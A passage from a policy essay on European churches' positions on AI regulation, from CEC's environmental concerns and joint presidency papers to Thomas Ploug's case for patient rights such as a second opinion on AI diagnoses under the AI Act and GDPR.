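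The group wanted the humanities and social sciences to have a place in the Commission's planned "lighthouse" research centre. It also proposed adding skills and education as a third part of the EU's strategy, alongside regulation and investment, and feared that ethics might otherwise become a checklist or a side course for developers. Peschl writes that Mark Coeckelbergh and Thomas Metzinger, both members of the Expert Group, similarly criticised the White Paper for containing no plans to train interdisciplinary experts in AI ethics.

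The AI Act does little about this, partly because it regulates products and their uses, not research centres or university courses. It lists diverse development teams as a possible subject for voluntary codes of conduct. Its preamble also recommends that developers work with experts on inequality and academics on projects for social and environmental benefit.

### The environmental cost

The group recognised that AI could help with climate research, disaster management and farming. It wanted the EU to weigh these benefits against the environmental impact of the "entire AI and information technology production cycle", not just carbon emissions. That would include mining, chip manufacture and electronic waste as well as the electricity a system uses. The group also thought that technology alone could not solve the environmental crisis. It called for a return to the sacred and a willingness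 to make sacrifices, which would be hard to require through regulation.

The AI Act names environmental protection among its aims, but its specific provisions are mostly about energy:

- Providers of general-purpose models have to document the known or estimated energy consumption of the model and give this to the authorities on request. They do not have to publish it, and many open-source models are exempt.
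- The Commission has to ask standards bodies for ways to reduce the energy and other resources that high-risk systems consume.
- Voluntary codes of conduct may cover environmental sustainability.

None of this requires a company to assess the impact of its whole supply chain. Other EU laws cover parts of it. Larger data centres must report their energy and water use, and importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold must check whether their purchases finance armed conflict. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that high-risk systems should also record their own energy consumption, but lawmakers left this out of the final Act. By August 2028 the Commission must report on progress towards standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models and consider whether binding measures are necessary.

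## Joint church papers, the 2025 charter and the 2026 call for actionable rights

CEC also raised AI in its joint presidency papers with COMECE. Of six papers written between 2020 and 2026, the first two were the most specific about AI. They were written while the Commission was still preparing the AI Act.

### From Germany's presidency to Ireland's

In July 2020, a month after the Thematic Group's comment, COMECE and CEC (2020) asked Germany's presidency to monitor the legislation that would follow the White Paper. They called human oversight of AI "central" and wrote that "algorithms are not impartial" and so had to be limited by the principles of non-discrimination and justice. They wanted special protection for data about religious beliefs, and a substantial role for churches wherever the debate touched on what a human being is.

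They also asked for a right "to be disconnected" but did not define it. It could mean that employees may ignore messages after work or that people may deal with a tax office without going online, and the two would require quite different laws.

Six months later, COMECE and CEC (2021) told Portugal's presidency that they welcomed compulsory requirements "limited to high-risk applications". This fits poorly with the Thematic Group's warning that two risk categories would leave too much unregulated. The two bodies also suggested a "risk-adapted regulatory system" for applications with a potential for harm, which sounds like the German scheme the group had favoured, but they did not ask for more categories. COMECE had favoured the German scheme too, so the softer position does not look like a concession to the Catholic side.

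The same paper supported the Commission's idea of using a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and warned against over-regulation. In it, the churches also asked for the Digital Services Act, then a proposal for governing online platforms, to secure decent conditions for people who find work through platforms, such as couriers. The final Act deals mainly with online content, advertising and marketplaces, and the EU covered platform work in a separate directive in 2024. Under the directive, only a human may decide to close a worker's account, and workers can demand an explanation and a review of automated decisions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

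CEC and COMECE's *Hungarian Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (2024) does not mention AI, although the AI Act entered into force a month into Hungary's presidency. It covers subjects such as war, migration, family policy and religious heritage. Their *Polish Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (2025) makes only one relevant request, for strict legal and ethical assessment of automated weapons, "such as uncrewed armed systems".

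CEC and COMECE repeated this request in *Danish Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (2025) and applied it to the European Defence Fund. In 2019, CEC had seen the Fund as possibly at odds with the EU's ethical aims. It now acknowledged a need for "effective European defence tools" and asked for robust oversight of them. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which the churches discuss at length in the same papers, probably explains much of the change.

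In the Danish paper, the churches also asked for schools to teach pupils how algorithms work and for the EU to explore using AI against human trafficking. They accepted that small companies need simpler regulation but defended the duty to report on sustainability. They did not mention the AI Act.

In their July 2026 paper, *Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, CEC and COMECE welcomed the AI Act as the world's first binding law on AI and insisted on "the primacy of the human being in all ethical questions". They wanted human agency, truthfulness and dignity to guide technological competition, and hoped that an AI summit planned for October would help. A postponement of the Act's high-risk duties became law that same month, but they did not comment on it. Endorsing the 2026 passage would not require a minister to change any policy, whereas in 2021 the churches had taken a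 position on the type and scope of the law.

### The Parliament's roundtable of November 2023

None of these six papers dates from the years when the Parliament and the Council negotiated the AI Act. On 15 November 2023, the Parliament held an Article 17 roundtable on AI, about three weeks before the negotiators reached a political agreement. Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, both spoke, so it was a good opportunity to make a last request to them.

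CEC did not have a speaker. The event's poster, the European Parliament's *Bridging the Gap* (2023), names only politicians and two academics. It does not show who was in the audience, but at least one Anglican seems to have been there, since centralanglican.be's *Article 17 Dialogue in the European Parliament* describes "a vigorous debate" on AI in the Parliament's library on 15 November. He attended as a bishop's adviser on EU affairs, not for CEC.

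### The updated Charta Oecumenica

On 5 November 2025, the presidents of CEC and the Council of European Bishops' Conferences (CCEE) signed the updated Charta Oecumenica in Rome. The charter, subtitled *Guidelines for the Growing Cooperation among the Churches in Europe* (2025), adds chapters on new technologies, peace and migration.

The churches start from the belief that human intelligence is a gift from God. They call science and technology "fascinating – and sometimes terrifying" products of human creativity, and they discuss AI together with cloning, human enhancement and new forms of communication. Their main worry is that if nobody manages technology for the common good, people will grow apart and knowledge and wealth will accumulate "in the hands of a few", which would endanger democracy. They still encourage Christians not to "demonise" new technologies.

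The chapter ends with four commitments:

- to foster digital literacy, so that people can make informed decisions about technology
- to encourage dialogue with public bodies and industry about the ethical, political and economic issues
- to promote ethical frameworks and guidelines for new technologies
- to support continuing evaluation of whether technologies serve the common good, truth and human dignity

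These are promises between churches, not demands on lawmakers. The charter is not binding under church law, and its authority depends on churches choosing to adopt it. In another chapter, the churches promise to present their concerns to the European institutions together. The commitments on technology are loose enough to suit very different churches. A parish could fulfil the first with an evening class on recognising fake videos, but it is hard to say what would break the fourth.

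### Thomas Ploug's argument

CEC's contribution to the Commission's seminar on 8 June 2026 was closer to a legal proposal. Magnus Brunner, the commissioner responsible for dialogue with churches, and Lucilla Sioli, director of the EU's AI Office, opened the event, according to Humanists International's *Humanists warn EU of AI monopolies, urge public ownership and human control* (2026). Thomas Ploug spoke for CEC about legal and regulatory tools. CEC reported that he argued regulation must empower the people AI affects as well as address risks. He said "actionable rights" would let people protect themselves and "shape where and how AI is deployed".

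The AI Act mainly imposes duties. A company that sells diagnostic software has to manage the software's risks, and an authority can check that it does. If this works, patients are safer without doing anything themselves. An actionable right is one the patient can exercise personally, for example by demanding an explanation.

Ploug has developed the idea mostly in medicine, with the bioethicist Søren Holm. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2023) start from the premise that no diagnostic system is perfectly accurate. They think regulators should not wait for a perfect one, because a system that matches the average doctor may already reduce costs. Even sensible regulation will therefore let some wrong diagnoses through, so patients should have a way to protect themselves.

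Suppose an AI system finds nothing wrong on a woman's lung scan, and her doctor accepts the result. She might have protected herself by refusing consent to the use of AI, or by insisting on a diagnosis made entirely by doctors. Ploug and Holm see three problems with relying on refusal:

1. It lets her avoid a faulty system but does nothing to correct the fault.
2. She loses the benefits of the system along with the risks.
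3. As AI improves, refusing will cost patients more, so they may start to consent out of habit.

A right to a second opinion avoids the first two problems and might reduce the third, though Ploug and Holm acknowledge that only empirical studies can settle this. The woman could keep the benefit of the first system and have an independent assessor check its result. The assessor could be a doctor or another AI system that is independent of the first.

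They keep the right to refuse AI but justify it differently, as a protection of the citizen "as a political actor". A patient may trust the software and still object to the role AI is taking in society. This helps explain Ploug's claim at the seminar that rights let people shape where AI is used.

Patients also need information to contest a diagnosis. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), Ploug and Holm divide it into information about the system's use of data, its possible biases, its performance, and the division of work between the system and health professionals. They later derived 14 more detailed requirements in *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* (2022). CEC's experts, by contrast, thought in 2020 that measuring each input's contribution would make any system explainable. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025), Ploug and Holm argue that current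 concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

In *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*, a 2025 Royal Society of Medicine commentary, Ploug and four colleagues argue that patients should be entitled to ask for the reasons behind an AI system's result, to decide whether it may be used on them and change their minds later, and to have a second opinion. Patients should also be able to refuse a diagnosis or screening that relies on public data about them, such as a search for signs of depression in their social media posts. Ploug and colleagues also give a reason for rights that is unrelated to faulty products, which is that patients differ in how much they care about accuracy, bias or the role of AI in their care, while a regulator has to set one standard for everyone.

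Ploug also leads a project on contestable AI in health care, law and finance, according to Aalborg University's *CONTESTABLE (AI)*. CEC endorses stronger individual rights in its press release but does not list any, so the right to a second opinion is Ploug's proposal rather than a CEC demand.

### What EU law already offers

People affected by AI already have some rights of this kind under the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

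| Right | Who can use it | Against what | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| To complain to an authority (AI Act) | Any person or organisation | A suspected breach of the Act | August 2026 |
| To an explanation (AI Act) | Someone who considers that a significant decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | A decision based on most of the listed high-risk systems | Disputed: August 2026 or December 2027 |
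| To human review and to contest the result (GDPR) | The person the decision is about | A significant decision made solely by automated means, where the law allows one by contract or consent | May 2018 |
| To information about the logic involved (GDPR) | The person the decision is about | A significant decision made solely by automated means | May 2018 |

None of them would help the woman with the lung scan much. Her doctor made the final diagnosis, so the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions would normally not apply. The AI Act's right to an explanation covers listed uses, including sorting emergency patients, but not ordinary diagnostic software, which counts as high-risk under separate rules for medical devices. She could complain to an authority, which would consider her complaint when supervising the market but would not have to correct her diagnosis.

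She also has no clear right to refuse. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* finds that neither the EU nor the Council of Europe explicitly recognises a patient's right not to be subject to automated medical decisions. *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* describes the people on whom AI is used as "almost entirely side-lined" in the Act. This is too strong for job applicants, whose right to an explanation covers recruitment software. It is close to the truth for patients, so Ploug's criticism is most convincing in his own field.

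The start date of the right to an explanation is uncertain. In *Quo vadis, AI?*, her speech for Humanists International at the June seminar, Dorothea Winter (2026) said that the planned delay of the high-risk duties to December 2027 would also delay this right. The right is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, and that chapter was due to apply from August 2026, so a rejected job applicant might argue that she can already use it. An employer could reply that the right depends on the high-risk category, whose rules do not apply yet.

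### Who would use the rights?

Rights that people must exercise themselves may do least for those who most need protection. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of responses to an Australian consultation, cites a forum run by the accounting firm KPMG. The forum wrote that the onus "shouldn't rest solely with victims" and wanted organisations to look for harm themselves. The analysis adds that discrimination is hard for individuals to see because it often shows only when someone compares many cases.

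Ploug and Holm themselves cite a good example of this. Researchers found racial bias in a widely used American program that selected patients for extra care. Correcting it would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A patient who asked why the program had not selected her could hardly have discovered the bias from her own case.

Illness makes the problem worse. Tamar Tavory of Bar-Ilan University and a co-author argue that regulators tend to imagine an "autonomous rights-holder", whereas patients are often anxious, confused or dependent on professional judgement. Both writers consider notice, transparency and remedies necessary but not sufficient.

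Ploug and Holm have a partial reply. They want rights to supplement risk-based regulation, although they say they prefer a rights-based approach overall. They also describe the second opinion as a positive right, meaning the health system must help provide it, not merely allow patients to look for one. Where patients can already get a doctor's second opinion free or cheaply, the same should apply to one from an AI system.

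This deals with much of the cost, but the patient still has to ask. Ploug and Holm note that people typically seek a second opinion when they have reason for doubt, and a woman who has just heard that her scan is clear may have none. Automatic second readings for serious conditions would protect her better, but they would be a duty on hospitals rather than a right she exercises.

Anyone may complain under the AI Act, so a church welfare service could report a benefits system that appeared to break the rules, even if none of its clients dared to. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain for them.

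Ploug's emphasis on individuals also differs from the position CEC took in 2019, when it criticised the EU for neglecting communities. A right to refuse AI does little to protect a minority language that voice assistants are displacing. In their 2025 commentary, Ploug and his colleagues do criticise risk-based rules for overlooking systemic and long-term effects, but the four patient rights they propose are all for individuals.

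### The other speakers in June 2026

The humanists were closest to Ploug on policy. Winter wanted every European citizen to have a right to human review of any consequential automated decision by a public authority or a company. She cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, partly because its software treated dual nationality as a risk factor.

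However, she insisted that a named person or institution answer for each decision, while Ploug would accept a second opinion from another AI system. These proposals address different failures, and a hospital could adopt both. A second system might catch a mistake that a busy doctor would miss, but it cannot take responsibility for the result.

Winter also wanted employers to consult workers before introducing AI that changes their working conditions, and a public trust modelled on the physics laboratory CERN to govern Europe's publicly funded computing infrastructure and training data. Neither demand appears in CEC's account of Ploug's contribution. The trust's council would include the EU's Article 17 partners, so the humanist proposal would give churches a formal role in governing AI. Winter criticised the plan to delay the high-risk duties, but CEC and COMECE did not mention that plan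 in their Irish paper a few weeks later.

The Orthodox speaker differed mostly on theology. Florin Pop, a computer science professor, represented the Orthodox churches' joint committee in Brussels, some of whose churches also belong to CEC. He too supported a human-centred approach, but Basilica.ro reported that he told a Romanian broadcaster that people can fully embrace dignity and freedom "only through the sacramental life of the Church". The report does not mention any legal request from him. His point would be hard to write into a regulation that also has to serve atheists and Muslims, but he may have meant it more as a reminder of what churches themselves can offer.

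COMECE's Emmanuel Agius spoke the next day, at the Parliament's seminar on health and well-being. COMECE's *Artificial Intelligence must serve the human person* (2026) summarises his argument that technical regulation is not enough without a robust understanding of human dignity and a commitment to the common good. He drew on *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, which is not a source of authority for CEC's Protestant and Orthodox churches. COMECE had welcomed the AI Act in February 2024, but Agius, like Ploug, thought the existing rules insufficient. Agius wanted a firmer ethical basis for them, while Ploug wanted to give the people affected more legal power.
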